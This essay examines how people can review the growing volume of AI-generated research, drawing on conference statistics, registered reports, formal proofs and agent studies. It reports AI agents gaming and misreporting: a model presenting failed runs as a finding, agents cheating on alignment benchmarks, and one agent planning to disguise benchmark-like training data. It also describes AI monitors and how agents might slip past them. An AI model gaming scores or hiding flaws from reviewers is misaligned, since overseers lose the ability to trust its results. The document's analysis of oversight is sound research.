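Epoch AI has tested language models on parts of its staff's work and graded the results by hand. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch does this work regularly, so the graders knew what an acceptable result looks like, which reviewers of new research usually don't.

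In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for an employee, but that Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement.

One of the errors is the kind that a reviewer of alignment research would need to catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The experiment ran and the numbers were accurate, so a reader of the write-up might well have accepted the conclusion. Errors in experimental set-up, like this one, are rare in the SPOT collection.

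Checking that the code runs would have missed it too. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks. Counting the best of three attempts at each task, an older Claude model wrote programs that ran on 92% of the tasks but gave a correct result on only 32%.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November 2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Graded by hand, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of automated benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and struggle to pick out the most important findings.

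They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is relevant to the AAR studies, where Claude models approved the code, ran the audits and confirmed the cheating. However, judging whether a transcript shows misbehaviour is a different task from comparing two pieces of research.

An average of 82% does not make a piece of research 82% reliable, because a report could meet nearly every requirement and still draw a false conclusion from a badly designed experiment. The requirement it misses could be the only one that matters to a company deciding whether to act on the report. Epoch's tasks are also few, and none are alignment research, so the descriptions of what went wrong are more informative here than the scores.

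*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that devises a machine-learning study, runs it and writes the paper. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the ICLR 2025 conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that AI had written some of the 43 papers under review, but not which ones.

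One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average level for acceptance. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as agreed in advance. The other two did not reach that level. The team also reviewed all three papers itself and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

Acceptance was an easy test, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, three average papers would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³). Only one of the three AI-produced papers was accepted, which is below the workshop's average, but three papers are too few to show that they were worse than the human ones.

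People had also filtered the system's output at each stage and checked that the code implemented the idea correctly. Conference reviewers often don't look at code, so the team had already done some of the most important checking. Yamada and colleagues list incorrect implementations, weak methods and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures, and an unfiltered sample would have shown whether reviewers catch these. Current systems are much stronger, so the result is now more useful as evidence about review than about how well AI can write papers. It shows that a fluent AI-written paper can satisfy three specialists, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed if the paper were wrong.

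### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people have verified AI research far faster than they could read it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Linford (2026) reports in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* that the code passed within hours and that a draft in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages. Reading that draft at ten minutes a page would take a mathematician about 20 years of full-time work. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after several independent checks.

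People still had to make sure the computer had checked the right thing. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but somebody must confirm that the theorem is the Riemann hypothesis, which says that every zero of a particular function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly 1/2. They must also check that the proof relies on no extra assumptions. These two checks require little reading compared with the proof, and the amount doesn't grow as the proof gets longer. The checking program could also contain a bug, so independent checks are useful.

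The agents in the April study could get a high score in ways that defeated the purpose of the research, because a passing score in alignment research is only a proxy for what people want to know. An agent proving a theorem has much less opportunity to do this. If the theorem is stated correctly and the checker works, any argument that passes is a proof, however strange it looks and whatever the agent intended.

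Certification also doesn't show why the hypothesis is true. A shorter version, at 76,000 lines, appeared five days after the first release, and mathematicians have a better chance of studying it. Michael Rubinstein (2026), an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

Experts had more to check in the case of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof, also in Lean, that the pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The definition of "well defined" is long and technical, so confirming that the formal theorem matches what physicists mean takes more expertise. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists chosen by OpenAI had affirmed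 the Lean version by 12 November, while a 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased.

The committee of five outside experts accepted the result, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) objected in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. Lean could not have detected this problem, because it checks whether each step follows and has no record of who thought of it first. The omission was unfair to the earlier researchers but did not make the theorem less certain. In alignment research, a missing credit could also hide an assumption that several papers share.

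## Records of how much research there is and how much people can review

A computer can check a 17-million-line proof in hours, but most research has no such checker. Careful review of that research is limited by the number of qualified people and the time they have. Machine-learning conferences publish some of the best figures on both.

### Submissions and reviewers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions to its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. Its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 people, as Verma reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026).

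ICLR counted 11,603 submissions in 2025 and 19,525 in 2026. A table by the AI researcher Denny Zhou, which Hiemstra (2026) shared on social media, lists 55,972 for 2027, more than for all previous years combined. The official 2027 count may be lower, because ICLR's 2026 count includes only valid, correctly formatted papers.

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers in 2026, according to Dudík's *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

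| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 0.6 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 21,674 | 0.9 |
| AAAI 2026 | nearly 29,000 | 28,000 (whole committee) | 1.0 |
| ICML 2026 | over 24,000 | 17,000 | 1.4 |
| ICLR 2027, if it had only the 2026 reviewers | 55,972 | 21,674 | 2.6 |

Some people on these lists may not write a review. ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 people wrote that year's 76,139 reviews, about 3,600 fewer people than the table lists.

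Adding up the conferences' figures would count some papers more than once, because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference. Rejection therefore saves less reviewing work than it seems to. If every conference accepted a random 27% of papers (ICLR's acceptance rate in 2026) and authors resubmitted each paper until it was accepted, the average paper would go through between three and four rounds of review.

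Researchers are also posting more preprints, which are papers they make public before or instead of peer review. arXiv, the largest preprint server, received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), an announcement on arXiv's blog, reports that staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. The moderators are volunteers who screen papers but don't review them in depth.

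On 1 October, arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions per calendar month, with no more than three active at once. It still received a record 42,152 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), but the daily rate was only about 1% higher than in September, which is a day shorter. One month is too short to tell whether the limit slowed the growth, and the limit can only affect people who would have submitted more than two papers.

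### How much of the growth comes from AI

A simple way to estimate AI's contribution is to compare recent growth with the earlier trend. arXiv's monthly submissions slightly more than doubled in the eight years to September 2024. If they had kept growing at that rate for two more years, the number in September 2026 would have been:

20,569 × (20,569 / 9,869)^(2/8) ≈ 24,700

The actual number was about 15,600 higher. The excess was 39% of that month's papers and 79% of the increase since 2024. AI is the obvious explanation for much of it, but the calculation can't separate AI from other causes, such as growing competition for jobs. It could also underestimate AI's effect, because researchers were already using language models by 2024, so the earlier trend includes some of that effect.

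Gault (2026) notes that researchers use language models to write code, analyse large datasets and design parts of experiments, as well as to write papers. A paper that exists because of AI therefore isn't necessarily bad, or even written by AI. But arXiv reports an increase in "thin papers of narrow scope", in dense papers written by AI, and in researchers splitting one study into several articles.

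In explaining its submission policies for 2027, ICLR says that much of the growth in machine-learning research came before AI tools could contribute much. It also reports a rapid recent rise in papers with no author qualified to review for the conference. These made up about 20% of submissions in 2026, or roughly 3,900 papers. ICLR rejected a quarter of them without review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. Many clearly contained low-quality or AI-generated material, but others were excellent papers by newcomers. Experienced researchers can also use AI to write too many papers, so the number of papers without a qualified author is a poor measure of AI's contribution.

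Software that detects AI-written text can estimate whether a person or an AI wrote the sentences, but not which of them did the research. A careful experiment that a person ran and described with a chatbot's help may look the same to this software as one that an agent ran from start to finish.

An editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* invited authors to discuss ten papers that the journal was about to desk-reject, or turn down without sending to reviewers. Most of the authors couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their own papers. We can't infer much about the average submission from ten papers that were already heading for rejection, but they do suggest that some papers reach editors before any person has understood them.

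In automated alignment research, agents do most of the work by definition, so the amount of research can grow as fast as a developer is willing to buy computing power.

### A model of reviewing capacity

Two quantities determine whether reviewers can keep up:

- hours needed = papers × reviews per paper × hours per review
- hours available = reviewers × hours per reviewer

In 2026, ICLR's reviewers wrote 4.2 reviews each. Papers received about four reviews each, assuming that the total includes reviews of papers that authors later withdrew. If a review takes four hours, each reviewer spent about 17 hours. For 2027, the same standard of review would require:

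- hours needed: 55,972 × 4 × 4 ≈ 896,000
- hours available from the 2026 reviewers: 18,054 × 16.9 ≈ 305,000

The 2026 reviewers could do only about a third of the work. Any one of the following changes would close the gap:

| Change | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | 18,054 | 53,100 |
| More reviews from each reviewer | 4.2 | 12.4 |
| Fewer reviews per paper | 4 | 1.4 |
| Less time per review | 4 hours | 1.4 hours |

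The assumption that a review takes four hours affects only the last row, because the size of the gap is the same however long a review takes. The number of papers matters more. AAAI removed about a fifth of its submissions before review because they broke its rules. If ICLR removed the same share, it would still need 2.4 times as many reviews as in 2026.

Cutting the number of reviews per paper would make decisions less consistent. If a single score has a reliability of 0.29, as the 2014 NeurIPS experiment implies, going from four reviewers to one would lower the reliability of a paper's average score from 0.62 to 0.29.

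ICLR plans to recruit the extra reviewers from among the authors. Its 2027 guidelines require each paper to have at least one qualified author who will review at least three papers, unless none of its authors qualify. Anyone with three or more submissions must review at least six papers. If 80% of papers each supplied a different reviewer, and each reviewer did the minimum of three reviews, papers would get an average of 2.4 reviews. Each reviewer would need to do five reviews to provide four per paper.

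Requiring authors to review is feasible, and it makes the number of reviewers grow with the number of papers. But one person can meet the requirement for several papers, so an author with 20 submissions may owe only six reviews. ICLR also expects the share of papers without a qualified author to be much higher in 2027 than the 20% it found in 2026.

The model also treats every reviewer as equally capable. A reviewer needs only one accepted paper at any of about two dozen conferences and journals to qualify. ICLR warns that people at the start of their careers may not recognise common mistakes in experimental design, and that a fast-growing field may not have enough experts for all the work people want to publish.

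Expertise is probably a tighter limit in alignment because the field is young and its community is small. The planned Alignment journal cites a survey in which 75% of editors said finding willing reviewers was the hardest part of their job. A specialist in image recognition can help clear a conference's backlog but may not be able to judge whether a test for scheming shows what it is meant to show.

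### Reviewing 1,601 methods

The gap is much larger for automated researchers. In the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, agents produced 1,601 methods for reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour. Suppose one expert reviews each method for four hours at $150 an hour, the rate that the study paid its human researchers:

- review: 1,601 × 4 hours = 6,404 hours, or about $960,000
- agents: 10 failures × 5 agents × 48 hours × $4 an hour = $9,600

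Review would cost about 100 times as much as running the agents. The figure for running the agents is a maximum, because runs could end early if progress levelled off, but it leaves out the hardware for training and testing the models. Training each method took about half an hour on one chip, or 800 hours in total, which would add $4,000 at an assumed $5 an hour. With that included, review would still cost about 70 times as much.

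All ten groups of agents could finish in two days if they ran at the same time. Reviewing their methods in two days would take about 400 people working eight-hour days. The 28 researchers who contributed ideas to the study would need nearly six weeks of full-time work to do the same review.

Four hours may be too long for many of the methods. The agents built on one another's code, so a reviewer who understood one method could probably review its variants quickly. Each method also came with a short paper, and an AI monitor rejected methods whose papers left out an important detail or differed materially from the code. If each review took 20 minutes, the total would fall to about 530 hours and $80,000, which is still eight times the cost of the agents. Review would cost the same as the agents only if it took 2.4 minutes per method.

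However, the calculation allows for only one reviewer per method, and four hours leaves little time to rerun an experiment and investigate the result.

Reviewers may not need to examine all 1,601 methods, because most of them are failed attempts. Reviewing the three best for each kind of misbehaviour would take 120 hours and cost $18,000. Chen and colleagues similarly ran simulated conversations and tests on larger models only for leading methods. With so few to review, a developer could also afford several specialists for each one.

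This is a sensible way to use experts' time, but flawed methods may be more common among the top-scoring methods than in the whole group. Suppose 1% of all methods have an undetected flaw that inflates their scores and makes them ten times as likely as the others to reach the top three. Then about 9% of the top methods will be flawed, or roughly three out of 30. A reviewer who catches 30% of serious flaws, as the BMJ's reviewers did, would miss about two of them.

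The discarded attempts also help reviewers judge the successful ones. An approach that worked in 20 out of 20 variations is more convincing than one that worked once in 20, but a reviewer who sees only the best result can't tell them apart. So reviewers need at least a summary of the failures, including how many times the agents tried each approach.

Selection also depends on the score being right. If a benchmark measures the wrong thing, it can rank bad methods above good ones, and nobody will look at the good ones. Developers can partly address this by having people check the benchmark itself, which takes the same amount of work however many methods the agents produce.

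Fuzzy tasks may have no score for selecting the best results. A developer with 1,601 arguments about whether a model is safe would need someone to judge them to find the best ones. The two NeurIPS committees in 2021 chose mostly different spotlights, so different experts might also choose very different arguments. An AI could sort the arguments, but the result would then depend on the AI's judgement of what matters.

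### Limits and desk rejections

Conferences and journals have responded to the overload partly by limiting how many papers they take for review. For 2027, ICLR allows each author to submit at most 20 papers, and only one of these may lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. If an author exceeds either limit, ICLR desk-rejects some of their papers at random. TMLR introduced annual quotas for authors in June 2026.

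ICLR's limit of 20 papers per author can't reduce the total number of papers much, since fewer than 0.2% of its authors exceeded that number the year before. ICLR says that 20 is still far too many for one person, but it didn't want to penalise junior researchers whose senior colleagues put their names on many papers. The limit on papers without a qualified author should affect more people. ICLR acknowledges that this limit also gives people a reason to add an established researcher who did none of the work.

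An AI company could set quotas for its agents too, for example by letting each group submit only three results. That would reduce the reviewers' work but rely on the agents to choose well.

Desk rejection takes less expert time than a full review, but it still takes some. ICLR desk-rejected 779 papers in 2026, partly because of invented references. Software looked up every reference in databases and on the web but raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a title into English, so at least three people examined each paper with flagged references. If a check this simple needs that much human confirmation, an automated search for faulty reasoning would probably need more.

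The organisers of Alignment journal want to use language models to find mistakes that an editor can easily confirm. If the system proves accurate, the journal might return flagged papers to their authors before an editor sees them. The organisers say that moving this work from reviewers to authors is justified only if the problems are consistently real and significant. The extra work would take little effort for AI agents doing research, though an agent could learn to pass the check without fixing the underlying problem.

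### Reviewers who use AI without saying so

Some reviewers deal with the workload by having a language model write their reviews. In 2026, ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model. ICLR (2025) warned that reviewers who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own papers desk-rejected.

ICLR ran two AI-text detectors on all of its more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which ones both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-written. Area chairs considered this when judging whether a review was poor. ICLR didn't want to punish reviewers who had reached their own judgement and used AI only to improve the wording. Requiring both detectors to agree should reduce false accusations, but it also lets more AI-written reviews through. ICLR doesn't report how many reviews the detectors flagged.

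Undisclosed AI reviews make review capacity look larger than it is. If two of a paper's four reviewers paste in reviews from the same language model, the area chair receives four reviews but may have little more than three independent opinions. The two AI reviews are likely to miss the same errors, and an area chair who doesn't know that a model wrote both has no reason to discount their agreement.

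ICML tried two policies on reviewers' use of language models in 2026. Policy A banned it completely. Policy B let reviewers use the models to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. In surveys, about 40% of reviewers strongly preferred Policy A and about 30% Policy B.

Dudík reports an experiment that randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to the two policies. The choice of policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence. Reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer under the permissive policy.

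In an anonymous survey of reviewers after the conference, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Only 1,486 people responded, and the true rates could be higher because people who broke the rules may have been less willing to answer.

Rule-breaking also makes the experiment harder to interpret, because the experiment compares policies rather than reviews written with and without AI. If, say, 80% of reviewers under the permissive policy used a language model, use would differ between the groups by 57.5 percentage points instead of 100, and the experiment would understate the effect of using one. The average effect on scores is still probably small, since the measured effect was close to zero.

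The result suggests that limited AI assistance did little harm to the review process as a whole, and that organisers can't rely on a ban to keep AI out of it. But similar average decisions don't show that reviewers caught the same errors, because those under each policy could have accepted the same number of papers while missing different flaws.

### Code review when output doubles

Programmers face the same problem, because AI can make code much faster to write but colleagues still have to review it. A company can at least count how many code changes its developers later revert, or undo. It might find, for example, that the share of reverted changes does not rise when developers double their output with AI's help.

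That would be an encouraging sign that the extra output had caused no obvious drop in quality, but the total number of bad changes could still have gone up. If developers revert 2% of changes, doubling the output from 1,000 changes to 2,000 raises the number reverted from 20 to 40.

The developers might also have changed what they counted as one piece of work. Someone under pressure to double their output can split a large change into two small ones, which may be easier to review and less likely to cause trouble. arXiv has noticed researchers similarly dividing one study into several papers.

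In alignment research, a steady share of reverted changes would probably be more reassuring about the code that runs experiments than about the conclusions drawn from them. Developers have automated tests for much of their code, and users complain when a program stops working, so a bad change has a fair chance of being noticed. A faulty research conclusion may cause no visible problem. For example, the code for GPT-6 Astra's faulty pilot experiment at Epoch AI ran normally, so nothing would have prompted a developer to revert it.

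An equivalent test for research would require checking for errors directly instead of waiting for reports of them. For example, a developer could double its agents' output, randomly sample papers from before and after the change, and pay experts to reproduce them. If the error rate stayed the same, that would show only that reviewers could handle twice as much work. The agents in the August study produced about 160 methods for each kind of misbehaviour in at most two days.

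## Registered reports, structured forms and paid review

Reviewers usually see a paper after the work is finished, when they can object to a badly designed experiment but can't stop it. They also can't see the analyses that the authors ran and left out. In a registered report, reviewers assess the question and method before the results exist. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) counted 295 journals that had adopted the format since 2013, most of them in neuroscience and the social and behavioural sciences.

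### The two stages

At the first stage, the authors submit their research question, any preliminary evidence and a study plan. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the method could answer it. If the plan passes, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan. The authors then carry out the study. At the second stage, reviewers check only whether the authors did what they proposed and interpreted the results responsibly.

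Committing to a plan in advance protects against selective reporting, in which researchers publish the results that worked and leave out the rest. Suppose a researcher tests a useless training method on five benchmarks, each with an independent 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. A reader who sees only the best benchmark will think the risk of a false result was 5%. If the plan names a single benchmark in advance, the risk is 5%.

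The format also makes it hard to fit a story to the results, because the journal receives the introduction before the study is run. A method might, by chance, reduce deception in long conversations but not in short ones. In an ordinary paper, researchers could then write an introduction explaining why long conversations were always the interesting case.

A bad measure can pass both stages of review. Suppose the plan is to measure deception with a test that the model can recognise as a test. The researchers could follow the plan exactly, report every number and still reach the wrong conclusion. First-stage reviewers can object while the researchers can still change the design, which should help prevent errors as well as find them. But if the reviewers also think the test is valid, they will approve it at both stages.

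Registered reports can also leave wrong inferences uncorrected, especially those that combine several studies. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* argues that even if every finding in psychology could be replicated, the field might only be collecting unconnected results. Ten registered reports on a model's safety could share a false assumption as easily as ten ordinary papers.

### The evidence from psychology

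Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is implausibly high. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, the studies would have needed a 96% chance of detecting a true effect. With a more typical target of 80%, at most 80% of results could be positive without luck or selective reporting. The 44% is easier to explain. If 52% of the hypotheses were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false positive would produce it:

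(0.52 × 0.80) + (0.48 × 0.05) = 0.44

Some of the gap may come from what the researchers chose to study. Authors decide whether to use the format, and those who doubt that an effect exists have the most to gain from a promise to publish. Scheel and colleagues therefore call reduced bias a plausible factor but don't attribute the whole difference to it.

Two other comparisons, described in *Preregistration in practice*, found smaller gaps. They looked at preregistered studies, whose authors file a dated plan that reviewers may or may not assess. Schäfer and Schwarz found 64% positive results in preregistered studies and 79% in others, and the median effect in the preregistered studies was less than half as large (0.16 against 0.36). Toth and colleagues found 48% positive results in preregistered studies and 66% in others. Perhaps filing a plan lowers the share of positive results less than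 having it reviewed and accepted does. But the share in ordinary papers ranged from 66% to 96% across the three comparisons, so the researchers must have sampled papers or counted results differently. The sizes of the gaps therefore aren't really comparable.

An older case comes from parapsychology, where a journal began reviewing study plans in the mid-1970s. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, compared the journal's registered and unregistered papers over 17 years and found circumstantial evidence that the practice reduced questionable research methods. Parapsychology is a useful test because most scientists think the effects it studies don't exist, so a high rate of positive results suggests unreliable methods.

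Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) tested more directly whether registered reports are better research, which a lower rate of positive results doesn't show. They asked 353 researchers to each review one of 29 registered reports and one of 57 comparison papers, in random order. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half covered similar topics in the same journals at around the same time. Reviewers rated eight qualities, including the rigour of the method, before reading the results, seven more after reading them, and four at the end.

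On average, the registered reports scored higher on all 19 criteria. The differences were large for rigour of method and analysis and for overall quality, but small for novelty. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* summarises the ratings of novelty and creativity as no different. Even no difference is reassuring, because critics had worried that the format would favour dull research.

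Comparing papers by the same author removes some differences between researchers, but an author may save the best-planned projects for registered reports. The outcome is also based on reviewers' opinions, and averaging hundreds of them removes much of the noise but wouldn't remove a shared tendency to be impressed by a detailed plan. The randomised trial proposed in *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek, 2022) would deal with authors' choice of projects, but not necessarily with the reviewers' shared bias.

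None of these studies measured whether reviewers agree more about plans than about finished papers. Grant panels also judge plans, and the evidence from them gives little reason to expect higher agreement.

### When nobody checks the plan

A preregistered plan helps readers only if someone compares it with the paper. In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues, several of them leading advocates of preregistration, reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that four laboratories using rigorous methods had achieved a very high replication rate for new findings. They wrote that they had preregistered their analyses, but critics who read the filed plans found that they left out the analysis behind the main claim.

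The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its editors also objected that the researchers had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The researchers accepted that their statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed the other concerns. Critics were able to find the problem because the plans had been filed, so the retraction doesn't show that preregistration fails. But the original reviewers had access to the same kind of record and let the claim through. Checking plans takes time, and a reviewer who trusts the word "preregistered" may check less than usual.

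### Frozen plans for AI agents

Workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 tried reviewing plans for machine learning experiments. Authors submitted proposals without results, reviewers chose among them, and the authors then ran the experiments. The workshops showed that the format can work in the field, but they weren't set up to test whether it made the findings more reliable. Speed is an obstacle, because an experiment may take a day while a panel of reviewers may take weeks to approve the plan.

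The problem is worse for agents that finish an experiment in half an hour. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues kept the written plan but gave the checking to AI monitors. Before training a model, each agent wrote a short paper without results. The paper explained why the misbehaviour arises and why the method should reduce it, cited at least five earlier works, and set out the training objective, data and settings. The agent also had to declare any other models used and confirm that no benchmark data had gone into training.

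The system then froze the paper under a permanent identifier and later posted the same text beside the score, so the agent could not revise its explanation. One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on a stronger model's answers. Another automatically compared every method's code with its paper, which is the comparison that failed in the Protzko case. The evaluator scored only the exact code that had been approved.

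The frozen papers differ from registered reports in three ways. No outside reviewer judged whether the question was worth asking. The papers explained why a method should work but could not claim an outcome, so they contained no numerical prediction that a result could contradict. And although each plan was written before its own result, a team of agents on its hundredth attempt had already seen 99 scores on the same data. Later plans could overfit to those earlier scores, and a held-out test has to deal with that.

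Freezing also did not stop agents from resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, because the paper could be completely accurate each time. Recording every run and reporting the average would remove the incentive.

A plan can also match the code and still mislead. One agent working on sycophancy wanted to put a wrong belief into its training prompts, and noted in its reasoning that this was exactly what a benchmark did. It decided it could defend the data as a general pattern if it varied the wording enough. Chen and colleagues found this because they could read the agent's reasoning, which a reviewer with only the short paper would not have seen.

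A developer could add human review by having people approve one plan for each kind of misbehaviour. Each plan would cover the benchmarks, the number of attempts, the held-out test and the result that would count as failure. With ten kinds, four reviewers per plan and four hours per review, this would take 160 hours, compared with 6,404 for reviewing every method once. The reviewers would not see the individual methods, but they could catch a bad benchmark before thousands of scores depended on it.

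### Whether alignment research needs advance plans

Jess Riedel, a physicist who helps run the new Alignment Journal, doubts that registered reports would be worthwhile there. When a reader asked whether the journal would accept papers based on their experimental set-up, Riedel replied that foundational and conceptual work is probably less vulnerable to publication bias than experimental psychology or economics. Riedel said registering such work would be more like preregistering papers in numerical mathematics.

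This seems right for proofs. If an agent discards 999 failed proofs and submits one that a computer accepts, the failures don't make the theorem less certain.

Conceptual arguments are different because nobody can check them as conclusively. Suppose a reviewer mistakenly accepts 5% of unsound arguments. An agent that writes 50 unsound arguments whose flaws are independent has a 92% chance of producing at least one that the reviewer would accept. If the agent can predict which one, perhaps by testing drafts on a model that imitates the reviewer, it can submit only that one. A registered report wouldn't help, because it relies on the reviewer judging a plan before seeing the result, and a conceptual argument has no separate result to withhold. A record of all the drafts would help, because the reviewer could see how many the agent had rejected and why.

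The objection is weakest for experiments. Numerical experiments are easy to repeat, which helps other people check them but also lets an agent keep trying until one works. With 20 independent tries and a 5% chance of a false positive on each, an agent will get at least one false positive 64% of the time. Researchers in the same discussion mentioned complaints that companies selectively publicise their successes and that safety researchers pick out the most alarming failures.

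Mandatory plans would be a nuisance in exploratory work, where researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. It is also hard for any one journal to require them, because authors who object can publish elsewhere. A company that runs its own agents can impose the rule on all of them and record every attempt. It could let agents explore freely, then require a fixed plan for the final test of anything it intends to rely on. Medicine takes a similar approach to late-stage trials, which were cited in the same discussion as a case where advance plans are feasible.

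### Structured forms and checklists

A form with specific questions might make reviewers look at the same things. Cortes and Lawrence proposed separate scores for machine-learning papers for roughly this reason. In August 2022, the publisher Elsevier introduced nine questions for reviewers at 220 journals, including whether the authors had described their methods in enough detail to repeat the study and whether the data supported the interpretation.

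Mario Malički and Bahar Mehmani analysed 107 manuscripts from 23 of these journals, each with two reviews. The two reviewers made the same recommendation for 41% of the manuscripts, compared with 31% at the same journals from 2019 to 2021. If chance alone would produce 30% agreement, which is plausible with four possible recommendations, kappa rose from about 0.01 to 0.16, still a low level of agreement.

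The pilot had no control group, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Agreement was also lowest on the questions where errors matter most. Reviewers at least partly agreed on flow and structure for 72% of manuscripts, but on whether the data supported the interpretation for only 53%, and on the statistics for 52%.

The form probably helped more with coverage. About 92% of reviewers answered every question, although none was compulsory. About half also wrote something like a traditional report in the comments box, and those reports typically covered only four of the form's topics. In an ordinary review, an editor often can't tell whether a reviewer checked the statistics and found them sound or never looked at them. With a form, the editor usually at least gets an answer, though a reviewer can write "yes" without checking.

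Trials of checklists have been less encouraging. In two randomised trials published in 2023, Benjamin Speich and colleagues reminded reviewers of ten important items that clinical trial plans or reports often omit. The reminders did not make the published articles more complete. A checklist could still help reviewers find errors rather than omissions. Many people who checked the stem-cell paper had not searched its tables systematically, and a form could prompt reviewers to do so.

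The Elsevier pilot didn't measure whether reviewers caught more errors. For alignment research, a useful form would need questions about known faults, such as whether the model could have recognised that it was being tested or whether the test questions had leaked into training. It would also need revising as agents make new kinds of mistake. Reviewers working through a fixed list may look less hard for faults that aren't on it, and answering every question could leave them time for fewer papers.

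### Paying for reviews and paying for errors

*Critical Care Medicine*, a medical journal, tested whether paying reviewers would bring in more reviews. From September 2023 to March 2024, it alternated between offering reviewers $250 for two weeks and offering them nothing. According to the science blog NeuroDojo (2025), the offer raised the rate of completed reviews by 8%, and reviews arrived about a day earlier. Their quality didn't change noticeably, but editors left about a third of them ungraded.

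If the offer raised completion from 42% to 50% of invitations, the journal would pay $12,500 for 50 reviews out of every 100 invitations. It would have received 42 of those reviews anyway, so each of the eight extra reviews would cost about $1,560. NeuroDojo quotes the researchers' estimate that a journal with 1,000 reviewed submissions a year and three reviewers per paper would pay $750,000 annually. Other journals may also lose some reviews, since paying reviewers doesn't immediately create more experts.

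Paying per review rewards reviewers for finishing. To encourage honesty and effort, economists have designed payments that depend on how well a reviewer predicts other reviewers' scores. But a payment based only on other reviewers' scores rewards reviewers equally whether they agree because a paper is sound or because they all missed the same flaw.

Error bounties pay reviewers for finding errors. The ERROR programme, which Malte Elson and colleagues started at the University of Bern in 2024, pays specialists up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check an influential published paper. They earn a bonus for any errors they find, up to 2,500 francs for the most serious. Authors are also paid, but they have to agree to take part, so the papers checked aren't a random sample of the literature.

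The bonus may give reviewers little extra reason to spend a day on a paper. If 10% of papers contain an error that earns a 2,500-franc bonus and a reviewer catches 30% of these errors, the expected bonus is only 75 francs per paper, so most of the incentive still comes from the basic fee. A larger bonus would encourage reviewers to search harder, but also to report more false alarms. Someone has to judge each reported error, so bounties add to the work per paper. They seem best suited to a few results on which a lot depends, or to a random sample whose error rate a developer wants to estimate.

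### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal combines several of these reforms. Its three main criteria for accepting papers are correctness, insight and value. Claims must be "worthy of belief", and papers must state serious caveats prominently. A paper must also improve people's understanding of intelligent systems, and it should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

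The journal concentrates on theory. It asks for claims that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark, and it welcomes negative results. Editors normally reject benchmark papers without review, along with training techniques supported mainly by their performance. Most of the 1,601 methods from the August study would be in that last group. The journal is therefore a test of how to review the conceptual work that worries Carlsmith, and it will do little to reduce a backlog of experiments.

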